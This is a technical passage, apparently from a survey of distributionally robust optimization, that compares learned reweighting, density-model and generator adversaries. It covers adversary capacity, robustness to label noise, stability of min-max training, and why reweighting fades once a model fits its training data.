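Even where labels are no issue, the realism of the generated data depends on the generator. A generator that has never learned a rare pattern does little to help the adversary find it, and a poor generator shifts the uncertainty set toward its mistakes. This risk is greater for Generative DRO, which measures distance from the nominal generator's samples, than for GAS-DRO, which checks the adversary against real data. In the M5 experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 20 products with the fewest days of zero demand, because the others would have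 made generation unstable. Yet a shop might most want a robust order for products that sell irregularly.

### Choosing among the three kinds of adversary

If the training data contain the cases that matter, even in small numbers, a reweighting network is the natural choice because its examples and labels are real. A density model gives the same kind of weights with more work, and is worth considering mainly when a suitable language model already exists and the failures are likely to follow patterns it can express. A data generator makes sense when important cases are missing altogether, a good generator exists for the domain, and the labels remain correct when the data change. A generator-based adversary should always be compared with ordinary training on generated data, which brought most of the gain in the electricity experiment and added almost no training time once the generator existed.

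| | Reweighting network (ARL, RP-DRO) | Density model (P-DRO) | Data generator (FlowDRO, GAS-DRO, Generative DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Labelled training data and a second network, often of the learner's size | A generative model with exact probabilities, fitted to the data first | A network that produces realistic data, usually fitted first, and a reliable source of labels |
| What it can represent | New mixtures of the training examples | New mixtures of the training examples, along patterns the model can express | Examples absent from the training data, if the generator can produce them |
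| What keeps it near the data | Limited network; KL penalty in RP-DRO | Fixed temperature and small steps | Wasserstein distance, generator's training loss or Sinkhorn divergence |
| Main risk | Extra weight on mislabelled examples | Noisy weights, especially on long sentences | Invented examples that are unrealistic or wrongly labelled |
| Cost | One more network to train alongside the learner | A probability for every token; too slow for images in the 2022 tests | About 3 to 13 times ERM's training time for GAS-DRO on electricity data; up to 20,000 adversary updates per decision for Generative DRO |

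## Deciding how much capacity the adversary gets

The argument for a learned adversary over a KL ball depends on the claim that an adversary too simple to single out individual examples can add weight only to errors that follow a pattern. If this is right, an intermediate capacity works best. Several experiments bear on this, but few vary only the adversary's capacity.

### From one cell to eight

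We can use the eight training examples from earlier to see the effect of capacity. Five are easy (loss 0.1), two belong to a neglected minority (loss 1.0), and one is mislabelled (loss 3.0). The adversary must give the same weight to examples it can't distinguish, and we call each such group a cell. At $\tau=1$, a cell's total weight is proportional to its size times $e^{\text{mean loss}}$.

An adversary that receives no useful information puts all eight examples in one cell. They share a weight, which must be 1 because the weights average 1, so the result is ERM. If the adversary has memorized the data, each example has its own cell. Each cell's mean loss is then that example's loss, and the weights are those of the KL ball.

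| What the adversary can tell apart | Two minority examples | One mislabelled example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one cell) | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Minority from the rest (two cells) | 33.6% | 11.1% |
| Minority, long sentences and the rest (three cells) | 28.2% | 24.4% |
| Every example (eight cells) | 17.5% | 64.7% |

In the third row, the long sentences are the mislabelled example and one easy example. Distinguishing sentences by length has nothing to do with the minority, but it lets the adversary put more weight on the mislabelled example, which hurts the minority.

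The number of cells is a poor measure of capacity. Even three cells, one each for the easy examples, the minority and the mislabelled example, give exactly the KL-ball weights, because the losses within each cell are equal. A better test is whether the adversary can separate the mislabelled example from all the others.

### Computationally identifiable subgroups

Lahoti and colleagues make this precise with a term from a 2018 paper on calibration by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Take a family $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1. A subgroup $S$ is *computationally identifiable* if some $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

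$$f(x,y)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad (x,y)\in S.$$

Which sets count as identifiable depends on $\mathcal F$. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function, then every set of examples is identifiable, including the set of mislabelled ones. ARL's adversary network plays the role of $\mathcal F$, but it outputs values between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

The simplest adversaries in use are linear, and on BiasedSST a linear adversary can protect at most one of the two neglected subgroups. Suppose its score for a review adds $a$ if the review has the prefix "so ," and $b$ if the label is positive. The neglected subgroups are positive reviews with the prefix, which score $a+b$, and negative reviews without it, which score 0. The two large subgroups score $a$ and $b$. Both pairs add up to $a+b$, so the neglected subgroups can't both score higher than the large ones, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The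 same holds for Waterbirds, where the neglected images show waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

Giving the adversary a separate linear function for each label lets it find both neglected subgroups of Waterbirds, but also makes it easier to find wrong labels. A mislabelled example has features that suggest one label while its recorded label is the other. Detecting such examples for both labels also requires the effect of the features to depend on the label.

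### Was race identifiable in ARL's data?

Lahoti and colleagues say that a linear adversary worked best on their small datasets, but they report no results for adversaries of other sizes. As indirect evidence, they trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the remaining features and the label, reasoning that an adversary can find a group if a simple model can predict membership in it.

| Accuracy of the linear model | Predicting race | Predicting sex |
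|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| LSAC | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS | 0.61 | 0.78 |

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* concludes that the protected groups are identifiable on Adult and LSAC and much less so on COMPAS. This matches ARL's results, which show gains on Adult and LSAC but no clear gain on COMPAS.

However, a model that always names the largest group is right as often as that group occurs. Lahoti and colleagues don't report the group shares, but about 90% of the white and Black people in the standard Adult data are white, and about 60% of the white and Black defendants in the standard COMPAS file are Black. The accuracies of 0.90 and 0.61 are therefore about what a model would get with no information. The law students in LSAC were also overwhelmingly white, so 0.94 is weak evidence too.

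The figures for sex are more informative. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so an accuracy of 0.84 is well above what always guessing "male" would achieve. On COMPAS, where about 81% are men, 0.78 is worse than always guessing "male". The exact shares of men depend on how Lahoti and colleagues filtered the data, but the table supports little beyond the identifiability of sex on Adult. An AUC for each group would have been a better test, since it doesn't reward a model for guessing the majority.

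The adversary's ability to predict group membership is also only a proxy for its ability to find the learner's errors, and an adversary can help a group without identifying it. On Adult, Lahoti and colleagues varied the share of high earners among the women in the training data. When that share was only 10%, the adversary gave the high-earning women much higher weights than the other women. As the share rose, the gap closed and then reversed. The adversary was correcting a class imbalance, which a linear function can do with the label alone.

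### Label noise in ARL

If limited adversaries can't isolate mislabelled examples, wrong labels should do less harm to methods that use such adversaries than to methods that rank examples by loss. Lahoti and colleagues tested this on Adult by randomly flipping a fraction of the training labels and measuring AUC for women on a clean test set, with ten repetitions. They compared against an earlier form of DRO by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), which uses a $\chi^2$-divergence ball. Its parameter $\alpha$ is the size of the smallest group it should protect, here 20% of the data.

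ARL and a form of DRO that protects every group larger than 20% of the data did about equally well as long as fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond 20%, DRO's performance dropped sharply. This makes sense because the mislabeled examples then form a group large enough for DRO to protect.

The test supports the claim only in part. At the moderate noise levels found in most datasets, limiting the adversary made no visible difference. Lahoti and colleagues also say that both methods are sensitive to label noise, since neither can distinguish an error on a correct label from an error on a wrong one. They didn't vary the adversary's size, so the experiment doesn't show that ARL's advantage above 20% noise comes from its linear adversary.

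### Label noise in RP-DRO

Michel and colleagues ran a similar test on BiasedSST, replacing each training label with a random one at probabilities from 0 to 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, average accuracy fell from about 85% to 65% for the nonparametric methods and by about 5 points for RP-DRO. Accuracy in each of the four subgroups fell quickly toward 50%, the level of guessing, under the nonparametric methods, while all four declined together and much more slowly under RP-DRO.

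A short calculation shows why a ball can do so badly. Michel and colleagues used a radius of $\kappa=1$ for the KL ball. If a set of examples makes up a share $s$ of the data, the largest share $v$ of the weight that the ball can give it satisfies

$$v\log\frac{v}{s}+(1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-s}=\kappa .$$

If 10% of the labels are replaced at random, and the random label is sometimes the original one, about 5% of the labels end up wrong. With $s=0.05$ and $\kappa=1$, the ball allows more than half of the weight, 56%, to fall on wrong labels. If the random label is always the other one, then $s=0.1$ and the figure is 69%.

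A smaller radius would have reduced the damage. At $\kappa=0.1$, wrong labels making up 5% of the data can get at most 17% of the weight. Michel and colleagues ran one setting per method in this experiment, so some of the 15-point difference may come from a radius that was too large for noisy data. But a smaller radius also limits the weight on any examples the ball might protect. The two neglected subgroups of BiasedSST also make up 5% of the data, so at $\kappa=0.1$ they too could get at most 17%. A ball has to allow a wrong label as much weight as a neglected review with the same loss, while a learned adversary can treat them differently. Of the two noise experiments, the RP-DRO one gives better evidence that it does.

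Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. Michel and colleagues used subgroup labels to help choose the checkpoints. The adversary, a copy of the learner's architecture, was also large enough to fit individual sentences, so something other than its size must have kept it from fitting noise. They attribute this to training the two networks simultaneously, because extra adversary steps lowered worst-group accuracy in a toy problem, especially for larger adversaries.

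### Which examples the adversary picked

Michel and colleagues also list the ten validation examples with the highest RP-DRO weights after one epoch, next to the ten with the highest loss. All ten RP-DRO examples are positive reviews that begin with "so ,", which make up one of the neglected subgroups. The researchers describe the high-loss examples as individually difficult sentences that don't share this pattern.

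Their comparison overlooks negative reviews without the prefix, which are as rare as positive reviews with it. Five of the ten highest-loss examples are negative reviews without the prefix, such as "that's a cheat," and one is a positive review with it. So six of the ten belong to a neglected subgroup, compared with all ten for RP-DRO, but the RP-DRO examples all come from the same subgroup.

The same omission affects the shares given earlier for the top tenth of examples, 26% by weight and 9% by loss. They show that the adversary concentrated on one pattern, but not that it found more neglected reviews overall, because the count leaves out half of them. A fuller test would report the share of each neglected subgroup at several points in training, since an adversary that overweights one subgroup early may shift weight to the other once the learner has improved on the first.

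### A weaker language model did at least as well

The closest thing to a test of adversary size on BiasedSST is an experiment in the P-DRO paper. Michel and colleagues replaced their six-layer Transformer adversary with a one-layer LSTM trained on the same data. The LSTM was a much worse language model, with a *perplexity* (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step) of 227.0, against 49.8 for the Transformer.

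| Adversary in P-DRO | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 35.0 ± 9.4 | 84.2 ± 2.1 |
| LSTM | 43.7 ± 4.9 | 86.6 ± 1.8 |

Mean worst-group accuracy differs by 8.7 points between the LSTM and the Transformer. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points, so the gap is less than two standard errors. Michel and colleagues also tuned the two models differently, searching three learning rates for the LSTM and seven configurations of learning rate, temperature and normalizer window for the Transformer. One of the Transformer's configurations reached 44.7% on the validation data, about the same as the LSTM's test result. The LSTM's advantage may therefore come as much from its simpler search as from its size.

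The safe conclusion is that P-DRO doesn't need a good language model. Only changes in the model's probabilities affect the example weights, and an LSTM can raise the probability of "so ," after a positive label as well as a Transformer can. The LSTM also isn't small in the sense that the claim requires. The tokenizer has roughly 30,000 tokens, and storing a vector of 256 numbers for each already takes several million parameters.

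The adversary's learning rate mattered more than its architecture. With the Transformer, worst-group validation accuracy ranged from 25.6% to 44.7% when only the adversary's learning rate changed, while a hundredfold change in temperature moved it by 5 points. When neither the model nor the adversary trains to its optimum, the learning rate helps determine which weightings the adversary reaches, so it is part of the adversary's capacity in practice.

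### Limiting the adversary's information

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), by Setlur and colleagues, is the most direct work on capacity. It limits how complicated the adversary's weighting can be and varies the limit. Setlur and colleagues assume that the shifts worth protecting against change the proportions of simple groups, which a few features such as background or lighting can describe once the label is known.

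To define "simple", they fix a prior $\pi$ over weighting functions before looking at the data. The adversary chooses its own distribution $\delta$ over those functions and uses the average of the functions drawn from it. The allowed weightings are

$$\mathcal W(\gamma)=\big\{\,\mathbb E_{w\sim\delta}[w]\;:\;\mathrm{KL}(\delta\,\|\,\pi)\le\gamma\,\big\}.$$

This KL divergence limits the information needed to describe the weighting, which can be small even when the weights are very uneven. It is unrelated to the KL divergence in RP-DRO, which penalizes uneven weights.

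Suppose the prior spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 describable groups. Choosing one of them takes $\log 1000\approx6.9$ nats, or about 10 bits. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, 56 of which show a waterbird on land. Picking out an arbitrary set of 56 images, such as a random set of labelling errors, takes about 435 bits. A limit between 10 and 435 bits therefore lets the adversary choose a describable group but not an arbitrary set of 56 images.

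Duchi and colleagues also restrict the weighting function, but mainly to make the worst case easier to estimate, a reason that weakens with more data. Setlur and colleagues keep the restriction regardless of the amount of data, because it is meant to exclude groups that nobody would want to protect.

In practice, the adversary is a small network that takes the features from the learner's last layer, along with the label, and outputs a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. It maximizes

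$$\mathbb E_p\big[(\ell-\eta)\,w\big]-\beta\cdot\text{(information penalty)},$$

where $\eta$ is a loss threshold. Without the penalty, the best weights are 1 for every example whose loss exceeds $\eta$ and 0 for the rest, which is the CVaR worst case. The strength $\beta$ therefore moves the method continuously away from CVaR.

The penalty takes two forms. In the first, a hidden layer turns each example into a noisy code, and the penalty is the KL divergence of the code from pure noise. A code dimension with mean $m$ and unit noise adds $m^2/2$ to the penalty. Marking two kinds of example with means of 2 and $-2$ therefore adds 2, and a dimension that carries no information adds nothing. In the second, the adversary has a linear layer with a penalty on the squared size of its parameters. The link to $\mathcal W(\gamma)$ is exact if $\pi(\psi)\propto e^{-\|\psi\|^2}$ and the adversary uses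 the same Gaussian centred on its own parameters, because the divergence is then $\|\psi\|^2$.

The linear version needs the penalty because a linear function of many features isn't simple. ResNet-50's last layer receives 2,048 features per image, and given 2,000 images, a linear function of that many features can generally separate any subset from the rest. Waterbirds has only about 1,100 images of waterbirds, so an unpenalized linear adversary could pick out any subset of them. ARL's linear adversary had much less capacity relative to the data on Adult, which has about 28,000 training rows and on the order of a hundred columns.

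### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem compares the learner fitted on $n$ examples with the best possible learner, both judged against the limited adversary. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the fitted learner's worst-case loss is higher by at most a constant times

$$\frac{M}{\alpha_0}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma+\log\frac1\epsilon+(d+1)\log\frac{L^2n}{\gamma}+\log n}{2n-1}} .$$

$M$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha_0$ the smallest share of the data that the worst case may concentrate on, $d$ the number of learner parameters, and $L$ a bound on how fast the loss changes. Setlur and colleagues take the theorem to mean that the estimation error grows with $\gamma$, so a tighter limit gives a better estimate.

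The formula does little to support this reading for neural networks. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, so the term with $d$ makes the bound far larger than $M$. The bound also falls as $\gamma$ rises until $\gamma$ reaches $d+1$, because $\gamma$ appears in the denominator inside the logarithm. This is probably a by-product of the proof rather than a reason to loosen the limit, but it means the theorem doesn't show that a tight limit is better.

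Setlur and colleagues point out another gap themselves. If the limited adversary can still separate the mislabelled examples, the estimate may be accurate and the learner still useless. They therefore also bound the *excess risk*, their measure of how pessimistic the solution is. For kernel functions, a smooth class with a limit $B$ on its size, the excess risk is proportional to $B$. For an online algorithm with convex losses, the game approaches its equilibrium after $T$ rounds at a rate of $\sqrt{\gamma\log n/T}$, so the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to $\gamma$. The excess risk there is at most a constant times

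$$\frac{M}{\alpha_0}\Big(1-\frac{1}{n^{\gamma}}\Big).$$

With $n=4{,}795$ and $\gamma=1$, the bracketed term is 0.9998, almost its maximum. The guarantee is meaningful only when $\gamma$ is well below 1, but then the adversary has hardly any choice, so the case for the method has to come from the experiments.

### What the information limit achieved

Setlur and colleagues compared both versions with CVaR DRO, the same game without a limit. They also included class balancing, which gives each label equal weight, and JTT (Just Train Twice), which trains once with ERM and then again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. CivilComments consists of online comments rated for toxicity, and each subgroup combines a toxicity label with an identity mentioned in the comment. The figures are worst-group accuracies over five runs.

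| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR DRO (no limit) | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Class balancing | 85.8 | 80.4 | 67.7 |
| JTT | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Noisy-code adversary | 86.3 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| Linear adversary | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Oracle group DRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

Limiting the adversary's capacity brought gains of roughly 9 to 16 points over CVaR, many times the standard errors. This is the strongest evidence that capacity matters. When Setlur and colleagues weakened the penalty, the results moved back toward CVaR's, and worst-group accuracy improved only under a strong constraint. They tuned all this with subgroup labels on validation data.

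Class balancing, which has no adversary, came within about a point of both versions on all three datasets. On clean data, then, a limited adversary avoided the harm that an unlimited one causes, but offered little benefit over class balancing, which needs only the class labels.

Setlur and colleagues tested whether the adversary gave the highest weights to minority images. They took the tenth of the training examples with the highest weights, and measured what fraction belonged to the minority and what fraction of the minority they included. The limited adversary scored much higher than CVaR on both measures, and higher than JTT on the first. As the penalty weakened, both scores fell toward CVaR's.

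A limited adversary can use more than one attribute at a time. On CivilComments, Setlur and colleagues also measured accuracy on 72 subgroups, including pairs of identities such as male and Christian. Worst-group accuracy was 62.9% and 62.5% for the two versions of the limited adversary, 56.5% for CVaR, and 63.0% for group DRO, which trained on the 16 basic subgroups.

### Why it resisted random noise

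Setlur and colleagues plot results for several levels of random label noise in the Waterbirds and CelebA training sets. The limited adversary clearly outperformed JTT and CVaR, which upweighted mislabelled points and so made the learner fit them. The paper also uses a synthetic dataset whose inputs contain a feature that causes the label, a feature that only correlates with it, and many noise dimensions. On this dataset, JTT mostly upweighted the mislabelled points, which the learner memorized through the noise dimensions, while an adversary limited to a few features upweighted only the minority.

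Their explanation is that simple functions can't separate randomly mislabelled examples from the rest. That holds if the adversary receives features unrelated to the true label. In their image experiments, however, it receives the learner's own last-layer features $h(x)$, and a two-class learner computes its prediction from the single number

$$m(x)=u\cdot h(x)+b .$$

The loss decreases with $m$ for positive examples and increases with $m$ for negative ones. An adversary with a separate linear function for each label can therefore rank every example exactly by its loss, by outputting $-m$ for positive examples and $m$ for negative ones. CVaR also ranks by loss, so a very simple function of these inputs can produce the weightings that CVaR would choose.

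The limit must therefore work differently from how Setlur and colleagues describe. A penalized adversary may follow whichever direction in the features raises the weighted loss most while keeping its parameters small. Backgrounds may be a strong direction in the features of a learner that relies on them, while scattered errors pull the adversary in no consistent direction. If so, the protection depends on the neglected subgroup standing out more than the noise, and could fail with more noise or a subtler subgroup.

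On BiasedSST, the adversaries in P-DRO and RP-DRO are less likely to single out mislabelled reviews because they receive the raw sentence. They would have to learn to judge a review's sentiment to find that it was mislabelled, but they can detect the prefix from a single token.

### The subgroups a limit leaves out

A capacity limit that stops the adversary from singling out wrong labels also stops it from singling out any real subgroup it can't express. All examples in a cell share a weight, so even if the adversary puts all the weight on one cell, the subgroup's share of the total weight can't exceed its share of that cell. Suppose a dialect makes up 2% of a speech collection and at most 10% of any cell the adversary can form. The dialect can then get at most 10% of the weight. If it is spread evenly over the cells, it stays at 2% whatever the adversary does.

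A subgroup that the adversary can't describe may also lose weight to other cells, as the minority pair did earlier when the adversary could split the data only by sentence length. A KL ball of radius $\kappa$ contains the distribution of every subgroup larger than $e^{-\kappa}$ of the data, whether or not the adversary could describe it. Limiting the adversary gives up this guarantee but puts less weight on noise.

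Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that they can make no statement about protected groups if the features and labels carry no signal about them. For Setlur and colleagues, the problem is built into their assumption that only simple groups shift. Their method did little where that assumption was doubtful. On satellite images from later years, accuracy in the worst region was 32.3% for the linear version and 32.4% for ERM. On tumour images from hospitals absent from training, average accuracy was 71.2% for the linear version and 70.6% for ERM, a difference well within the noise. The method did no harm there, while the other robust methods mostly fell below ERM.

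### Choosing the capacity and the inputs

The adversary's inputs should be chosen before its size, because they determine which examples it can tell apart at any size. Columns that plausibly track neglected cases, such as region, recording device or source, belong in the input even if the learner doesn't use them. Identifiers, exact timestamps and other nearly unique values should be left out, because they let even a linear adversary pick out single rows. The learner's features help a small adversary find spurious correlations, but they also reveal the learner's losses, so they suit data with reliable labels. When labels are doubtful, raw inputs or features from a model that never trained on the task are safer.

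A linear function for each label is a sensible starting point for the adversary. If there are many times more examples per label than input features, the adversary can't memorize much. Otherwise it needs a penalty, whose strength is easier to vary smoothly than the number of layers. The best strength differs between datasets, so it has to be tuned for each one. For the noisy-code version, Setlur and colleagues settled on 0.1 for Waterbirds and 0.005 for the satellite images. The adversary's learning rate and number of steps also need tuning, because a large network that learns slowly can behave like a small one.

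Two checks can show when the capacity is too high without using subgroup labels. The first flips a random 5% of the training labels and records how much of the total weight the flipped examples get. An adversary that can't find them gives them about 5% of the weight, so a share of 30% means that it can. The second applies the adversary to held-out examples. If it raises the weighted loss much more on the training data than on new data, it has memorized particular examples. Both checks favour weak adversaries, since an adversary that gives uniform weights passes them.

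A test with flipped labels should be paired with a planted subgroup that the adversary ought to find. Michel and colleagues planted one by starting some sentences with "so ,". The planted pattern should be about as hard to detect as the failures that matter, since even a very weak adversary will find a fixed first word. The right capacity is the smallest that finds the planted subgroup while giving the flipped labels little extra weight. If no setting does both, the adversary's inputs don't separate neglected cases from wrong labels, and collecting a better input or a small set of subgroup labels is likely to help more than trying another network size.

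## Keeping the two networks' training stable

In ordinary training, a small enough gradient step lowers the loss, so a rising loss curve signals a problem. With an adversary, a rising loss is no longer a reliable sign, because each network's step changes the other's objective. The two networks can keep adjusting to each other without converging. Training can also fail without an obvious sign when the learner fits every training example and the adversary's weights no longer matter.

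### Why two players can circle

A very small game shows the problem. Suppose the data consist of two equal-sized subgroups, A and B, and the learner can only trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other. Its loss is $1-x$ on A and $1+x$ on B. The adversary gives A a weight of $1-y$ and B a weight of $1+y$. The weighted average loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-y)(1-x)+\tfrac12(1+y)(1+x)=1+xy,$$

so the learner moves $x$ to lower $xy$ and the adversary moves $y$ to raise it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where both subgroups have the same loss and the same weight.

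With simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the updates are $x\leftarrow x-0.1y$ and $y\leftarrow y+0.1x$. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

$$(x-0.1y)^2+(y+0.1x)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2),$$

which is larger than the old one wherever the players start. After 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$. When the learner neglects B, the adversary raises B's weight and the learner improves on B. By the time the two losses are equal, B's weight is still high, so the learner overshoots and neglects A. A full turn takes about 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never turn it inward.

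Other update rules behave differently on the same game. In alternating updates, the adversary responds to the learner's new position instead of its old one. In the *extragradient* method, both players take a trial step, compute gradients at the trial point, and use those gradients to update from their starting points.

| Update rule (step 0.1) | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps, relative to the start |
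|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | Within about 5% of 1, circling indefinitely |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, with $y^2/2$ subtracted from the adversary's payoff | About 0.01 |

The term in the last row pulls the adversary back toward even weights, and it is nearly the same thing as RP-DRO's KL penalty. The weights $1+y$ and $1-y$ have a KL divergence from uniform weights of

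$$\tfrac12\big[(1+y)\log(1+y)+(1-y)\log(1-y)\big]\approx\tfrac{y^2}{2},$$

so subtracting $y^2/2$ corresponds to a temperature of $\tau=1$. At other temperatures the squared radius of the spiral changes by a factor of about $1.01-0.1\tau$ per step, which is below 1 only if $\tau$ is larger than the step size. At $\tau=0.01$ the players still move outward, by a factor of 1.57 in 100 steps. The exact threshold doesn't carry over to neural networks, because it depends on how strongly each network reacts to the other. But it shows that a penalty can be present in the objective and still be too weak to stabilize training.

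ARL has no such penalty, so its damping has to come from the learner's side. By symmetry, adding $x^2/2$ to the learner's loss would have the same effect as the penalty. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, provides some of this curvature when the learner is unsure, but very little once it is confident.

### The update schedules in use

ARL alternates, taking one learner step and then one adversary step. P-DRO and RP-DRO update both networks at once, using the losses and weights from a single batch. Some generative methods let the adversary take many steps for each learner step. In Generative DRO's navigation experiment, for example, a risky task used 40 adversary updates for each update of the robot's path. AGRO goes furthest, training the grouper in a single phase between two phases of learner training.

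The argument for taking many adversary steps per learner step is that DRO minimizes the learner's loss under the worst case, so the learner's gradient is only correct if the adversary is close to that worst case. The extra steps are practical when the learner is a 12-step path. They are much less practical when the adversary is as large as the learner, since ten adversary steps per learner step would take about five times as much compute as simultaneous training.

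The theory of simpler games favours alternating over simultaneous updates. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) reviews earlier results on how many steps each rule needs when both players' objectives are strongly curved and training starts close to the equilibrium. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, the number of steps is roughly proportional to $\kappa$ for alternating updates and to $\kappa^2$ for simultaneous updates, a hundredfold difference when $\kappa=100$. These results describe only the last stretch of training, and none of them is about reweighting.

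### Giving the adversary extra steps

Michel and colleagues (2022) tested how taking several adversary gradient steps between classifier updates affects RP-DRO. They trained a linear classifier on a toy problem with two domains, one of them severely under-represented. The adversary was either linear or a small network with one hidden layer of 2 or 4 units. Averaged over five runs, worst-domain accuracy fell as the number of adversary steps rose, and it fell more for the larger adversaries.

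They ran this test because RP-DRO's adversaries are large enough to reproduce the KL ball's weights, yet give much less weight to noisy examples. Michel and colleagues suggest that simultaneous updates keep the adversary from reaching those weights, because the learner changes after every adversary step, before the adversary can fit the individual hard examples of any one learner. If so, the update schedule limits the adversary, and training it to optimality would recover the nonparametric method.

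The toy test shows that an adversary closer to optimal can produce a worse learner, and that one step each is a reasonable default. It is much weaker evidence for the explanation. An adversary with 4 hidden units has about 20 parameters and can't come close to weighting thousands of points separately, so accuracy can't have fallen because the adversary reached the nonparametric solution. The linear adversary is even further from that solution, and it also did worse with extra steps.

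The paper's appendix on stability suggests a different cause. With one adversary step per classifier step, every run with the linear adversary converged to equal accuracy on both domains. With more steps the training curves became erratic, and at 100 steps the classifier failed to converge. The runs with 2 hidden units were also unstable, and sometimes reached worse solutions than simultaneous updates did.

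The two-subgroup game shows how a nearly optimal adversary can make training oscillate. For a given $x$, the optimal KL-penalized weights have $y=\tanh(x/\tau)$. At $\tau=0.01$ and $x=0.05$, B's loss is higher by only 0.1, but B gets 99.995% of the weight. The learner's next step of 0.1 takes $x$ to $-0.05$, where nearly all the weight switches to A. The step after that brings $x$ back to 0.05, so the learner alternates between these two points forever. An adversary that takes one small step at a time can't switch its weights this abruptly.

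Michel and colleagues state that when both models are linear, the toy problem is convex for the learner and concave for the adversary, so any point where training comes to rest is the global solution. This can't be exactly right if the toy problem used RP-DRO's exponential weights. With those weights, the adversary's payoff for a fixed learner is bounded, and a bounded function can't be concave over all parameter values unless it is constant. The payoff is concave in the weights, but the adversary controls the weights only through its parameters. The convergence they observed is still informative, but their argument doesn't guarantee that training reached the global solution.

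The test also doesn't separate the schedule from the adversary's overall speed, because ten adversary steps at a given learning rate do much the same as one step at ten times that rate. As described, the toy data contain no wrong labels, although the schedule is supposed to explain resistance to them. Repeating the BiasedSST label-noise experiment with 1, 5 and 20 adversary steps would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is correct, RP-DRO's accuracy should fall toward that of the KL ball as the number of steps rises.

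### When the learner fits every training example

Even when training is stable, reweighting has little effect once a large learner has fitted the whole training set, because the losses are then nearly zero. RP-DRO's optimal weights also return to uniform when the losses differ by much less than $\tau$. ARL's adversary can keep its weights uneven, but they still multiply these small losses.

Sagawa and colleagues measured the effect with group DRO, which is given the true subgroup labels and so should be the easiest case. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. In the rows for standard settings, every model got at least 99% of its training examples right, even in the worst subgroup.

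| | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong parameter penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard settings | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong parameter penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard settings | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

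The strong penalty on large parameters was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the learner was BERT, a larger penalty gave similar or worse results, and only early stopping helped. Neither remedy works without weights on the examples. On Waterbirds and CelebA, both lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy, because a model that can't fit every example loses accuracy on the small subgroups first. The penalty or the early stop keeps the learner from fitting every example, and the weights then determine which ones it fits.

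*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains this for any method that minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change during training. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, so the parameters can only move within the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every example. The weights affect the path the parameters take, but every method that reaches zero training error ends at that point.

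Suppose two examples have perpendicular inputs of length 1. With a squared loss and a step size of 0.1, the error on an example with weight $q$ shrinks by a factor of $1-0.1q$ per step. If the first example has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, then after 20 steps 15% of the first example's error and 82% of the second's remain, compared with 36% of each under equal weights. After 1,000 steps, less than 0.01% of either error remains, and the model is almost exactly the one that ERM finds. Early stopping works because it ends training while the weights still affect the model.

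Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks with a squared loss. For any input of bounded size, the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network shrinks to zero as the networks get wider. With a penalty on the parameters' distance from their starting values, the difference is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the final training loss, so a penalty that leaves the training loss near zero also leaves the two networks' predictions nearly the same. In their demonstration, a linear model learned from six images of digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO ended with identical parameters at a penalty of 0.1 and with different ones at 10.

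For classification with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without bound, and only their direction converges. In a linear model, that direction separates the classes by the widest margin, regardless of the example weights. The loss on an example with margin $z$ and weight $w$ falls off like $e^{-z}$, and the margin grows roughly as $z=\log t+\log w$, where $t$ is the training time. Multiplying the weight by ten adds about 2.3 to the margin, a difference that becomes negligible as $\log t$ grows.

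Zhai and colleagues discuss using a loss that falls off like $1/z$. In the perpendicular example the margin then grows as $(wt)^{1/3}$, so multiplying an example's weight by ten makes its margin 2.15 times as large, however long training lasts. Another remedy is to add data or start from a better pretrained model, because the final solution depends on the training inputs and the starting point. This favours adversaries that generate new examples, since those examples enlarge the space in which the parameters can move. ARL, P-DRO and RP-DRO only reweight real examples, so the argument applies to all three.

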